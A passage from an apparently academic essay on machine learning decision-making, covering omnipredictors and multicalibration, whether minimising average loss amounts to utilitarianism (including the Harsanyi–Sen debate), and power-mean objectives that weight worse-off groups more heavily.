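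Another, more ordinary statistical explanation is that unweighted estimates are often more precise than weighted ones. Autor and colleagues object that unweighted training should then have beaten weighted training without any adjustment, and it did not. This objection seems hasty, because unadjusted predictions estimate a different quantity from the one that minimises the weighted loss, so they would score badly on that loss however precise they were. About 190 of the roughly 64,000 training images showed pneumonia, and weighted training relies so heavily on them that it may be imprecise for that reason alone.

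Two applications are enough to refute the assumption that training on one's own objective always gives the best results by that objective, but not to show that adjusting afterwards is always better. Both involve classifying images with large networks already trained on other pictures, and six of the seven rows use the same extreme ratio. An earlier study by three of the four researchers, which covered only whether an X-ray showed pneumonia, found a statistically significant but economically small effect. Autor and colleagues circulated the new results as a working paper, without peer review. Still, the results give Jeffrey's division of labour some practical support, because they suggest that even someone certain about the costs may do better to leave them out of training.

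### One predictor for a whole family of losses

Training on a proper loss does not guarantee that one model will suit every user. A model from a limited class usually cannot get every probability right, and the loss determines which inaccuracies it has. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, in which the true probability of a positive outcome is $x_1/(x_1+x_2)$. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the ideal boundary between the two decisions is the line $x_2 = x_1$. If a false negative is three times as bad as a false positive, the threshold is 0.25 and the ideal boundary is the steeper line $x_2 = 3x_1$. A linear model adds up weighted features, so changing its threshold shifts the boundary but leaves its slope the same. A lender who trained such a model for one of these cases could not turn it into the best linear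 model for the other by changing the threshold afterwards.

An omnipredictor is a single model that avoids this problem for a whole family of losses. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the family and $\mathcal{C}$ a comparison class of decision rules. For each loss $\ell$, let $k_\ell$ be the function that turns a probability into the action with the lowest expected loss if that probability were correct. For error costs, $k_\ell$ just applies the threshold $t$. A model $p$ is an omnipredictor if, for every $\ell$ in $\mathcal{L}$,

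$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,\ell(Y, k_\ell(p(X)))\,] \;\le\; \min_{c \in \mathcal{C}}\, \mathbb{E}\,[\,\ell(Y, c(X))\,] + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small allowance for error. In words, a user who learns the loss only after training can adjust the model's probabilities and do almost as well as the best rule in $\mathcal{C}$ for that particular loss, without looking at the data again.

A model that gave everyone's true probability would work for any loss, but nobody can learn such a model from a limited sample. Gopalan and colleagues showed that a weaker property, multicalibration, is enough. Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum had introduced it in 2018 to protect subgroups from unfair predictions.

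A calibrated model can still be unfair to a minority. Suppose a model estimates a 20% risk of illness for each of 1,000 people, 900 from a majority and 100 from a minority, and 162 of the majority and 38 of the minority are ill. The estimate is calibrated because 200 of the 1,000 are ill, but the true rates are 18% for the majority and 38% for the minority. With a testing threshold of 25%, the hospital would test nobody, when it ought to test the whole minority. A multicalibrated model is calibrated within each of many subgroups, which may overlap. An algorithm builds one by finding a subgroup and a level of prediction at which the average outcome differs from the estimate, correcting the estimates there, and repeating until it finds no large discrepancy.

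The link to losses comes from imagining a simulated population with the same people, in which each person's outcome is a random draw using the model's own probability. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) separates the two facts that connect this simulation to reality. If the model is calibrated, acting on its probabilities leads to the same average loss in both populations. If it is also right on average within the groups that a rule $c$ treats differently, a property known as multiaccuracy, then $c$ has the same average loss in both. In the simulation, the model's probabilities are correct by construction, so no rule can beat $k_\ell$. Putting these facts together gives

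$$\text{real loss of } k_\ell(p) = \text{simulated loss of } k_\ell(p) \le \text{simulated loss of } c = \text{real loss of } c$$

With approximate calibration the equalities become approximate too, which is where the $\varepsilon$ comes from.

The original theorem covers all convex losses that do not change too abruptly, including the squared, absolute and logistic losses. It requires only an algorithm that can find a rule somewhat better than guessing whenever the class $\mathcal{C}$ contains a reasonably good one. Gopalan and colleagues also showed that the guarantee can fail for non-convex losses, and for comparison classes slightly larger than the one used to define the subgroups.

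### What the guarantee costs and what it leaves out

Later work has greatly reduced the amount of data that omnipredictors need. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) considers forecasters such as weather services, whose many users have different things at stake. If such a forecaster had to do as well as every possible decision rule, it would need to learn the true probabilities. With ten features and few assumptions about the data, halving the error could take about 4,000 times as many cases.

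Restricting the comparison class makes the task far easier. Gibbs and Tibshirani prove that methods designed directly for omniprediction need about four times as many cases to halve the error, the same multiple as for a single loss. Methods that rely on multicalibration can need nearly six times as many.

Some of the most efficient methods produced randomised predictors, which might give two patients with identical records different probabilities by chance. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) showed how to avoid this without substantially more data. It illustrates the difficulty with two equally common types of person, one that never has the outcome and one that always does. A predictor that gives the first type one-third with probability 2/3 and two-thirds otherwise, and does the reverse for the second type, is perfectly calibrated. Calibration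 is lost if each type instead gets a fixed prediction of either one-third or two-thirds. The paper's method uses narrower ranges of possible predictions for types of people who appear often in the data, so that fixing the random choices afterwards has little effect on calibration.

*Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) extended the guarantee to users who also care about different subgroups. An intensive care doctor and an actuary could use the same model with different losses and different sets of patients, and each would do nearly as well as with the best comparison rule for their own problem.

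*Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, October 2026) shows that an omnipredictor need not be calibrated, multiaccurate or multicalibrated. Its average prediction can even be far from the overall rate of the outcome.

The proof starts from a comparison class that is too weak to detect any pattern in the outcomes. Suppose half the patients are ill and no rule in the class does noticeably better than guessing. A model that says 50% for everyone is then an omnipredictor. Raising the estimate to 100% for the ill patients and leaving it at 50% for the healthy ones cannot increase the loss, because the only estimates that change move towards the truth. The new model is therefore also an omnipredictor, but its average estimate is 75% when only 50% of patients are ill.

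This is a problem for anyone who hoped that an omnipredictor could fill the role of Jeffrey's scientist. Every healthy patient in the example would be told that she had a 50% chance of being ill. The model still qualifies as an omnipredictor because the definition compares losses and does not require the probabilities to be true.

Casacuberta and colleagues also studied loss outcome indistinguishability, a stronger condition than omniprediction. It requires the model's probabilities to correctly predict how its losses will compare with those of each rule in the comparison class. They prove that, under mild assumptions, this condition requires a form of both calibration and multiaccuracy. A deployer who wants to give people honest risk estimates therefore has a reason to ask for more than omniprediction.

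### The choices that separation leaves in place

Separating prediction from decision makes one value judgement, the choice of threshold, easier to see and change. A hospital can publish its threshold, and a critic can calculate what would happen with a different one. Several other choices still come before or during training.

The label is the most important of them. Obermeyer and colleagues studied a case where predicted spending stood in for medical need. Omniprediction would have let each health system apply a different loss, but no adjustment to the spending estimates would have made them estimates of need.

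The choice of features also matters, because a probability depends on the information used to estimate it. Among applicants with a certain income and level of debt, 80% might repay. Among those who have also paid their rent on time for years, the figure might be 95%. Both figures can be correct, and the same applicant could belong to both groups. A bank with a threshold of 90% would refuse her if it ignored rent payments and approve her if it counted them.

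The strength of the guarantee also depends on the comparison class. If that class contains only rules that treat everyone alike, a model that predicts the average risk for everyone is an omnipredictor. People therefore learn very little from an advertised guarantee unless the deployer names the comparison class.

Jeffrey leaves the valuing to whoever acts on the probability, so the threshold reflects that party's costs. In lending that is the bank, and a more accurate estimate of an applicant's chance of repaying gives her no say in the threshold. The guarantee also holds for bad purposes as well as good ones. *Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Livni-Navon and colleagues, 2022) describes a lender that must give loans to a protected group but whose loss function penalises it whenever a member of that group repays. The policy that minimises this loss gives the loans to the people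 most likely to default.

### Limited budgets and other shared requirements

The original guarantee covers objectives that are averages of individual losses. For these, the best action for a patient depends only on her own probability. This no longer holds when patients compete for a limited resource. If 300 patients are above the threshold for a treatment and the hospital can treat only 100, whether a particular patient should get it depends on how ill the others are. Even with perfect probabilities, the hospital cannot choose whom to treat by adjusting each estimate in isolation.

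Hu and colleagues solve it by making the adjustment for the whole population at once. They simulate outcomes from the model's probabilities, find the policy that stays within the budget and minimises the chosen loss in that simulated population, and then apply the policy to real people. The same method handles parity constraints, which require some rate to be equal across groups. Users can choose both the loss and the constraints after training.

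The guarantees hold only if someone names the groups in advance and the model meets the calibration or multiaccuracy conditions within each one. The policy may also need each person's group membership as an input. If the groups were defined by race alone, for example, a deployer who later realises that a rule harms older women in rural areas has no guarantee for them.

Hu and colleagues add that their results extend to objectives that combine several averages, as long as a small change in the averages cannot cause a large change in the objective. The highest of several group averages meets this condition, because it can never change by more than the average that changes most. So a deployer should also be able to use the method to minimise the average loss of the worst-off group, provided the groups were fixed before training.

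The worst-off individual is harder to protect in the same way, because the deployer would have to treat every combination of features as a separate group, and most of those groups would contain too few past cases to learn from.

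## Whether minimising average loss is utilitarian

The formulas for empirical risk minimisation and utilitarianism are similar. Several writers go further and conclude that anyone who minimises average loss has adopted a utilitarian ethic, knowingly or not. If they are right, a deployer who picks model A can draw on the utilitarian defences of adding up gains and losses, and must also answer the objections to doing so.

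### The claim and its proponents

The most explicit version comes from Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, who want researchers to borrow from welfare economics, the branch of economics that evaluates how a society shares out limited resources. They define the welfare that a policy $\pi$ produces as

$$\text{welfare}(\pi; w) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,w(x)\,u(x,y;\pi)\,]$$

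Here $u$ is the utility that a person with features $x$ and label $y$ gets under the policy. A "social planner", a real or imaginary authority, chooses the weight $w(x)$, which sets how much each person's utility matters. If every weight is 1, the result is utilitarian welfare. Accuracy is also an unweighted average, so Rosenfeld and Xu conclude that anyone who maximises it is in effect taking a position on how to distribute value.

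They treat correct predictions as a scarce resource that the choice of model distributes. Model A makes 915 correct predictions, 855 for the majority and 60 for the minority. Model B makes 895, with 810 for the majority and 85 for the minority. A richer class of models may contain one that predicts correctly for more people, but someone still has to choose which people those are.

Diaz (2024), in *Pessimistic Evaluation*, says much the same about search engines and recommender systems, which researchers usually compare by their mean usefulness over a sample of queries or users. He calls this average utilitarianism, says it aligns well with empirical risk minimisation, and finds it implicit in almost every experiment in his field. In a discussion of European regulation, Bringas Colmenarejo, Nannini and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Agreement With European Values*, treat it as obvious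 that objective functions usually have a utilitarian motivation, and give the point a single sentence.

In making the comparison, Rosenfeld and Xu also describe what accuracy misses. Their example is a school that has money to help some students pass a final exam and trains a model to predict who would benefit. Even a very accurate model would not account for how much passing matters to each student, for students who turn the help down, or for those who learn to look like good candidates.

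### Five assumptions, tested on diagnosis and lending

For average accuracy to be a measure of social welfare, several things have to be true. Rosenfeld and Xu list five:

1. People gain from correct predictions about themselves.
2. Everyone gains the same amount from a correct prediction.
3. The possible outcomes are correct and incorrect predictions.
4. The prediction directly determines what the deployer does.
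5. Everyone's utility has the same weight.

Only the fifth expresses a moral principle that utilitarians hold. The others connect accuracy to welfare, and how well they do so depends on the application.

Rosenfeld and Xu give medical diagnosis as an example of a case where people want accuracy for its own sake. This seems broadly right, since a patient with pneumonia wants the doctor to find it and a healthy patient wants to be told she is healthy. Lending is different, because an applicant wants the loan and doesn't particularly care whether the bank's forecast about her is accurate.

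| What happens | Zero-one loss | What it means for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| The bank approves her and she repays | 0 | She has the loan and can afford it |
| The bank approves her and she defaults | 1 | She has the money, then charges and a damaged credit record |
| The bank refuses her and she would have repaid | 1 | She misses out on a loan she could afford |
| The bank refuses her and she would have defaulted | 0 | She is disappointed, but perhaps better off |

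The first and last rows have the same loss, although most applicants would much rather be in the first. Approval is also not always good for the applicant. Card and Smith point out that a loan can transform one person's life, while easy credit can lead another into financial ruin.

The assumption of equal gains is false in both applications. Two patients may have the same cancer, but an early diagnosis might save one of them and make little difference to the other, who is already dying of heart failure. Loan applicants differ in the same way. Rosenfeld and Xu show how to drop the assumption. If $v$ is the value of a correct prediction to the person concerned, the objective becomes

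$$\underset{h \in \mathcal{H}}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,v \cdot \mathbb{1}\{y = h(x)\}\,]$$

where $\mathbb{1}\{y = h(x)\}$ is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. This is a better approximation to what a utilitarian wants, but someone has to find out the values of $v$. Asking people is risky, because those who exaggerate how much they need a correct prediction are more likely to get one. Economists prefer to infer values from choices. Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, gives the example of someone who is indifferent between two apples and three euros, so that the apples are worth three euros to her. The method puts a price on each person's gain, but a rich patient may be willing to pay more for a correct diagnosis than a poor patient who needs it just as badly.

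Treating correct and incorrect predictions as the only outcomes leaves out everybody except the decision subject. A missed case of tuberculosis harms the people the patient goes on to infect, and a bad loan can harm the bank's employees. Card and Smith criticise common measures of fairness for considering only the people a decision is directly about and only its immediate effects. They cite the American subprime mortgage crisis to show how much damage lending can do when lenders ignore its wider effects. Their criticism applies equally to average loss. Empirical risk minimisation also compares only the models in $\mathcal{H}$, whereas Card and Smith think a consequentialist must consider every option, including not automating the decision.

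A lender that approves and refuses loans automatically comes close to meeting the fourth assumption. A hospital usually does not, because a doctor reads the model's output and then decides whether to order another test, start treatment or do nothing. But diagnosis meets a related condition that lending may not. Rosenfeld and Xu explain that basing a decision on a predicted label makes sense only if knowing the true label would be enough to decide well. The doctor's next step does not change whether a patient has pneumonia today, but the loan size and interest rate, which the bank sets, may affect whether a borrower defaults.

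Minimising average loss may not weight people equally, even though the mean gives every record a weight of $1/n$, because the records may not cover everyone. Kasy notes, as do Card and Smith, that a bank observes repayment only among the applicants it has approved. If it has always refused a certain kind of applicant, such people do not appear among the labelled cases, so errors about them have no weight in the empirical risk.

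### Weights inferred from a finished model

One could try to rescue the claim by dropping the requirement of equal weights and looking for some set of weights under which the chosen model maximises welfare. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, prove that such weights always exist, given certain assumptions about utility. They imagine a planner who has a budget $B$ of some good and gives an amount $h_i$ to each person $i$ so as to maximise

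$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, u(x_i, h_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i \le B$$

More of the good always increases a person's utility, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. Let $m_i$ be the gain in utility from giving person $i$ slightly more. At the best allocation, $w_i m_i$ must be the same for everyone, since otherwise the planner could do better by moving some of the good to a person for whom it was higher. The weights must therefore be inversely proportional to the gains:

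$$w_i = \frac{k}{m_i}$$

where $k$ is a constant. Hu and Chen then run the argument backwards. They take the decisions of a loss-minimising classifier, calculate each $m_i$, and obtain the weights under which a planner would have made the same decisions.

For example, suppose two people share £50,000 and the utility of money is its logarithm, so the gain from an extra pound is 1 divided by what the person has. If one gets £10,000 and the other gets £40,000, the weights on their utilities that make this the best division are 0.2 and 0.8. If they get £1,000 and £49,000, the weights are 0.02 and 0.98. In this example, any division that leaves each of them with something is the best one for some pair of weights.

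The proof does not depend on the decisions having minimised a loss. It would also work for decisions made by lottery, or by an official who favoured his friends, so it cannot show that minimising loss has any special connection with utilitarianism. A utilitarian starts with equal weights and then finds the best allocation, which restricts what she can recommend. Hu and Chen respect this difference by reserving the name "Benthamite" for equal weights and using "Rawlsian" for putting all the weight on the person with the lowest utility.

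They aim to work out how much weight a set of decisions implicitly gives each person, so that people can ask whether those weights are fair. They also criticise parity constraints on welfare grounds, showing that such constraints can make both groups worse off. Kasy suggests using such weights to measure social power, by showing whose interests a policy serves.

Inferring weights is harder when the good is indivisible, as with a decision to approve or refuse a loan. Hu and Chen say that the proof still works if $m_i$ becomes the whole gain from a positive decision. But suppose three applicants want the only available loan, which would increase their utilities by 6, 3 and 2. The formula gives them weights of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, so each weighted gain is 1. A planner with these weights would be indifferent about who got the loan. All three choices are optimal, so the weights cannot explain why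 the bank chose one applicant over the others.

A simple repair is to look for weights that give recipients a higher weighted gain than everyone else. If the bank lends to the first applicant, equal weights work, giving weighted gains of 2, 1 and 2/3. Putting all the weight on the first applicant also works. If the bank lends to the third, weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give weighted gains of 0.6, 0.6 and 1.4. Suitable weights still exist, but there are many of them, so a loan to the first applicant is compatible with both Bentham's principle and favouritism.

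Hu and Chen's result depends on their assumption that a positive decision always benefits the person who gets it. If a loan would ruin an applicant, no positive weight on her welfare can make lending to her better than not lending the money at all.

Models A to D show that a choice of model reveals little. Let $\lambda$ be the number of majority errors that count as much as one minority error.

| Model | Weighted number of errors | When it is lowest |
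|---|---|---|
| A | $45 + 40\lambda$ | $\lambda$ below 1.8 |
| B | $90 + 15\lambda$ | $\lambda$ between 1.8 and 36 |
| C | $126 + 14\lambda$ | $\lambda$ above 36 |
| D | $144 + 16\lambda$ | never |

B is better than A if a minority member's error counts more than 45/25, or 1.8, times as much as a majority member's, and C is better than B only if it counts more than 36 times as much. A deployer who picks A may count everyone equally ($\lambda = 1$) or give the minority no weight at all ($\lambda = 0$). A deployer who picks B may count a minority error as 2 or 35 times as bad as a majority error.

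The value of $\lambda$ also combines a fact about harm with a judgement about whose harm matters more. Suppose a wrong prediction does twice as much harm to members of the minority, perhaps because they have less money to fall back on. Then $\lambda = 2$ even if everyone's welfare counts equally, and the weighted totals are 125 for A and 120 for B. A utilitarian would choose B, although A has the lowest average loss. Someone else might choose $\lambda = 2$ to give more moral weight to a group that was already worse off, and nobody could tell from the choice of model alone which reason was behind it.

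### Whose gains the objective adds up

All this assumes that the loss has something to do with the welfare of the decision subjects, and often it does not. Kasy gives a typical objective for decisions such as hiring and lending:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,h(X)\,(Y - c)\,]$$

For a bank, $h(X)$ is 1 if it approves the applicant and 0 if it refuses, $Y$ is what the applicant pays back, and $c$ is what the loan costs the bank. Each term is the bank's profit from one applicant, so the sum is the bank's total profit and doesn't trade off gains and losses between people. Kasy points out more generally that machine learning optimises a single objective, while society contains many people whose objectives conflict. Diaz notices something similar in commercial search, where average usefulness often rises and falls with revenue.

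Adding the applicants' money to the bank's would not make the objective utilitarian either. According to Kasy, some models in the field of law and economics add up money across people, so an extra euro counts as much for a billionaire as for someone who is starving. Utilitarians originally assumed that money does less good the more of it a person has, which would favour giving the euro to the starving person.

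In *Expected Utilitarianism*, Roff (2020) makes a similar claim about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase the total numerical reward it receives over time. She argues that this amounts to hedonistic act utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that leads to the most pleasure. Reward takes the place of pleasure, and in both cases one chooses an action by estimating how much reward or pleasure will follow. Some object that "utility" means something different in mathematics than in moral philosophy. Roff replies that the mathematics behind reinforcement learning draws on von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose idea of utility goes back to Bentham, and that the concept has the same content in both fields.

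A shared history is weak evidence for this, because words often change meaning when they move between fields. More importantly, Bentham's total includes the pleasure of everyone affected, while the program's total includes only its own reward. Roff's example of act utilitarianism going wrong is someone who jumps a queue because it will bring her more pleasure than waiting. That is egoism, since a utilitarian would also have to count the lost time and annoyance of everyone behind her. Roff recognises part of this difference when she says that utilitarians rely on moral feelings, education and concern for other people, while a reinforcement learner has only a reward and an instruction to maximise it.

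Card and Smith make a more careful comparison, between reinforcement learning and rule consequentialism. On that theory, people should follow whichever set of rules would have the best overall consequences. In a slightly simplified version of their notation, the best set of rules is

$$\pi^* = \underset{\pi}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, v(s_{t+1})\right]$$

where $\pi$ tells people what to do in each situation, $s_{t+1}$ is the state of the world after step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much the future counts. The standard objective in reinforcement learning has this form too. The theory becomes utilitarian only if $v$ is the sum of everyone's welfare, and an engineer can put clicks or profits there instead. So Roff has found a structural similarity with consequentialism, but whether a particular program is utilitarian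 depends on its reward.

### Cases, people and scales

Even if the loss on each case did measure harm to the person concerned, an average over cases could still differ from an average over people. Diaz points out that over-represented kinds of input can dominate the mean. Suppose a hospital has 100 scans from 50 patients, 10 with six scans each and 40 with one. One model misreads 10% of the scans from the first group and 30% of those from the second, which is 6 + 12 = 18 errors. Another model misreads 25% and 10% respectively, which is 15 + 4 = 19 errors. The first model has the lower average loss per scan. But if we average the error rates of the 50 patients, the first model's average is 26% and the second's is 13%.

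Whether either average is utilitarian depends on how much harm each mistake does. If every misread scan does the same harm, six of them harm a patient six times as much as one does, and a utilitarian should count misread scans. If one misread scan ruins a patient's treatment and any others add no harm, a utilitarian should count the patients with at least one misread scan. An engineer cannot tell which case applies from the loss function and the data alone.

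Who belongs to the population also matters. With a fixed set of people, as Diaz notes, ranking systems by average utility is the same as ranking them by total utility. The two rankings can differ if the deployer can leave people out. Suppose the deployer of model A stopped serving the minority. The average error would fall from 8.5% to 5%, but the number of people with a correct prediction would fall from 915 to 855. If each correct prediction does the same good and people outside the service get nothing, the total benefit would fall even though the average benefit per person served would rise.

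Another difficulty is that an average depends on how much worse one error is than another, as well as on which is worse. Absolute loss and squared loss rank all errors in the same order, because squaring the sizes of two errors does not change which is larger. Yet for the hospital predicting lengths of stay, the best prediction was 3 days under absolute loss and 10 days under squared loss.

This affects comparisons between people as well. Suppose each person's loss is the probability that the model is wrong about them, which we can take to be their group's error rate. These probabilities add up to 85 for model A and 105 for model B, as before. If we square each probability first, the totals are 18.25 for A and 11.25 for B. Both scales rank the models the same way for any one person, since a lower probability also has a lower square. But A has the lower total on the first scale, and B has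 the lower total on the second.

Doubling everyone's loss, or adding the same constant to it, doesn't change how average loss ranks models. The zero-one loss on a single prediction has only two values, so any rescaling that keeps an error worse than a correct prediction only stretches or shifts them, and the ranking stays the same. When a loss has more than two values, other rescalings can change the ranking, so a utilitarian needs a reason to prefer one scale to another.

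### Harsanyi's theorem and the reply to it

The economist John Harsanyi offered such a reason in 1955, in what is now called the Aggregation Theorem. It is probably the strongest argument for adding up utilities. He made two main assumptions. One is that each person's preferences among gambles, and also society's preferences, satisfy the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, so that each can be represented by an expected utility. The other is the Pareto condition, under which society must be indifferent between two options if everyone in it is. Mongin (1994) quotes Harsanyi as saying that the theorem relies only on Pareto-optimality and the postulates of Bayesian rationality. The conclusion is that society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

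$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i u_i + b$$

An example with two people, Ann and Ben, explains most of the proof. Each can end up with a utility of 0 or 1, and $W(1,0)$ is society's utility when Ann has 1 and Ben has 0. Consider two ways of using a coin toss. In the first, heads gives 1 to Ann and 0 to Ben, and tails does the reverse. In the second, heads gives 1 to both and tails gives 0 to both. Ann has a 50% chance of getting 1 either way, so she is indifferent, and so is Ben. By the Pareto condition society must be indifferent too, which means that

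$$\tfrac{1}{2}W(1,0) + \tfrac{1}{2}W(0,1) = \tfrac{1}{2}W(1,1) + \tfrac{1}{2}W(0,0)$$

Rearranging this gives

$$W(1,1) - W(0,1) = W(1,0) - W(0,0)$$

The left-hand side is how much society values Ann's gain when Ben is well off, and the right-hand side is how much it values the same gain when he is badly off. Since they are equal, Ben's situation does not affect the value of helping Ann. A similar argument shows that the value of a gain to Ann is proportional to its size in utility. Only weighted sums of utilities meet both conditions.

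This rules out penalising inequality between people's utilities, and also maximising the lowest utility, a rule that Harsanyi rejected. An egalitarian can respond by denying one of the premises. She may prefer the second coin toss because it always leaves Ann and Ben equal, even though neither of them prefers it. She would then be rejecting the Pareto condition for gambles, which is a real drawback, though perhaps one worth accepting.

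The theorem does not specify the weights. A stronger Pareto condition, under which society must prefer an option if someone prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative, ensures that they are positive but not necessarily equal. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (2012, first published in 1991), Weymark therefore describes Harsanyi as deriving "weighted utilitarian" rules. Harsanyi's other theorem comes closer to equal weights. It concerns an impartial observer who ranks societies as if she had the same chance of being any of their members. This resembles the definition of expected risk, which is the expected loss of a person drawn at random from the population. The resemblance supports a utilitarian reading of average loss only if the loss measures how badly things go for that person.

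Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi had not established utilitarianism, and Weymark developed the objection. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities represent a person's choices among gambles. The theorem shows that social utility is a weighted sum of these utilities, but it does not show that they measure how well anyone's life goes. Suppose welfare runs from 0 to 100, and Ann and Ben are both so cautious that their utilities are the square root of their welfare. One policy leaves Ann with 100 and Ben with 0, while another leaves each with 36. Someone who wants the greatest total welfare must choose the first policy, since its total is 100 rather than 72. But if the weights are equal, Harsanyi's formula ranks the second higher, because 6 + 6 is more than 10 + 0.

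*Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (Weymark, 2005) summarises the objection as the claim that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is ordinal, meaning that only the order of the numbers matters, whereas utilitarians need cardinal utility, in which the sizes of the differences matter too. Weymark grants that John Broome and Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he does not think it rescues Harsanyi's conclusion. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) complain that utilitarians had made little effort to answer Sen, and respond themselves by adding assumptions to the theorem so that its conclusion can have a utilitarian interpretation.

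*A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism* (Greaves, 2016) defends Harsanyi differently, by rejecting the objection's assumption that "well-being" already refers to a precise quantity we can compare with von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. If nobody has settled what makes one gain in well-being twice as large as another, then choices among gambles are a reasonable way of settling it, and Harsanyi did as much for utilitarianism as anyone could coherently ask. On this view, the example of Ann and Ben is suspect because it assumes a scale from 0 to 100 without explaining where the scale came from.

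Greaves's reply is a serious challenge to anyone who cannot say where their scale comes from. But people seem able to judge that one pain is much worse than another without thinking about gambles. If such judgements have any authority, they could conflict with the utilities that explain a cautious person's choices.

Engineers rarely derive their loss functions from people's preferences between gambles, as Harsanyi's argument would require. In principle, they could. If a patient is indifferent between an unnecessary biopsy for certain and a 5% risk of a missed cancer, then a missed cancer is 20 times as bad on her utility scale, and a hospital could use that ratio in its loss function. But engineers don't choose squared error for predicting lengths of stay by asking patients such questions. Even if a hospital asked every patient, it would learn only how each compares her own outcomes. It would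 still have to decide how much one patient's biopsy counts against another's, and Card and Smith doubt that anyone can yet measure well-being in a way that allows fair comparisons between people.

### When average loss is utilitarian

We can now state a sufficient condition for the claim to be true. Suppose everyone whom the decision affects appears in the average exactly once, and that person $i$'s loss is related to their welfare $u_i$ by

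$$\ell_i = c_i - k\,u_i$$

where $k$ is a positive number that is the same for everyone and $c_i$ does not depend on the model. The total loss is then a constant minus $k$ times total welfare, so the model with the lowest average loss is also the one that a utilitarian would choose from that class. The constants $c_i$ can differ between people, since they do not affect the comparison between models. The value of $k$ cannot, because then a unit of welfare would count for more in some people than in others.

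A screening programme for a non-infectious disease might come close to meeting this condition, if patients had similar amounts to gain and doctors acted on the results. A bank that minimises its own lending losses does not, and neither does a deployer who picks model A without finding out how much an error harms members of each group. Average loss always has the additive form of utilitarianism, but it has utilitarian content only when something like this condition holds.

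This weakens the defence of average loss more than it weakens the criticism. A bank cannot defend its model by claiming that it produces the greatest happiness if the objective left out the applicants' happiness. But someone who thinks small benefits to many people should not outweigh a severe loss to a few can object to model A whether its loss function measures welfare, money or mistakes.

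## Giving more weight to those the model serves worst

Anyone who rejects model A because its errors fall heavily on the minority needs another aggregation rule. A prioritarian objective gives extra weight to reducing large losses, while a worst-group objective depends only on the group with the highest average loss. One formula covers both objectives and the ordinary average, and a deployer can move between the three by changing a single number.

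### The power mean of group losses

Write $r_g$ for the average loss of group $g$ and $w_g$ for the group's share of the population. The power mean with exponent $p$ is

$$M_p = \left(\sum_g w_g\, r_g^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$, $M_p$ is the average loss. With $p = 2$, we square each group's loss, average the results and take the square root. As $p$ grows, the largest loss dominates the sum, and in the limit $M_p$ is the loss of the worst-off group. The table gives $M_p$ for the error rates of the four models.

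| Model | $p = 1$ | $p = 2$ | $p = 10$ | $p = 40$ | Limit (worst group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.5% | 13.5% | 31.8% | 37.8% | 40% |
| B | 10.5% | 10.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% | 15% |
| C | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| D | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |

A has the lowest value when $p$ is below about 1.5, B when $p is between about 1.5 and 33, and C when $p$ is above about 33. D never has the lowest value. C is lowest only at such large exponents because it is just one percentage point better than B for the minority but four points worse for the majority, which is nine times as large.

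The exponent also determines how much one more error counts in each group, because its weight is proportional to $r_g^{\,p-1}$. Under model A with $p = 2$, an extra minority error counts eight times as much as an extra majority error, because 40% is eight times 5%. Under B it counts 1.5 times as much, and under C the two count equally. The extra weight goes to whichever group has the higher loss, so the majority would get it if the error rates were reversed, whereas a fixed weight on the minority would stay the same however well the minority did.

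### Axioms for adding up harm

There are many other ways to give large losses more weight, so why use powers? Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, derives the power mean from conditions that economists usually impose on measures of welfare. He applies them to harm instead, and calls the resulting total "malfare". Five of the conditions are standard:

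1. If some group's loss rises and no group's falls, the total rises.
2. Swapping the groups' names makes no difference.
3. Tiny changes in the losses cannot make the ranking jump.
4. A group whose loss is the same under two models has no influence on which model is better.
5. Multiplying every loss by the same positive number does not change the ranking.

Together, these conditions imply that we must compare models by a sum of powers or logarithms of the groups' losses. Cousins adds that doubling every loss should double the total, and that the total should be 1 if every group has a loss of 1. Only the power means satisfy all seven conditions. A further condition, adapted from the Pigou–Dalton principle in economics, is that the total must never increase when every group's loss moves closer to an unchanged average. This requires $p$ to be at least 1.

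The fourth condition is the easiest to dispute. Someone who cares about the gaps between groups might want to know how a third group is doing before choosing between two models, even if that group does equally well under both. The worst-group objective also fails the first condition, because an extra error in a better-off group doesn't change the objective's value. It therefore belongs to the family only as a limit.

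Maximising a power mean of benefits can give a different answer from minimising a power mean of losses. To favour the worse off, a rule for benefits needs $p$ to be at most 1, and $p = 0$ gives the geometric mean. If we take accuracy as the benefit, the geometric mean for the two groups is 90.7% under A and 89.5% under B, so A ranks first even though the rule gives extra weight to the group with lower accuracy. This happens because the relative gap between the groups is much smaller in accuracy than in error. Under A, the minority's error rate is eight times the majority's, but the majority's accuracy is only about 1.6 times the minority's. B ranks first only when $p$ is below about −1.3.

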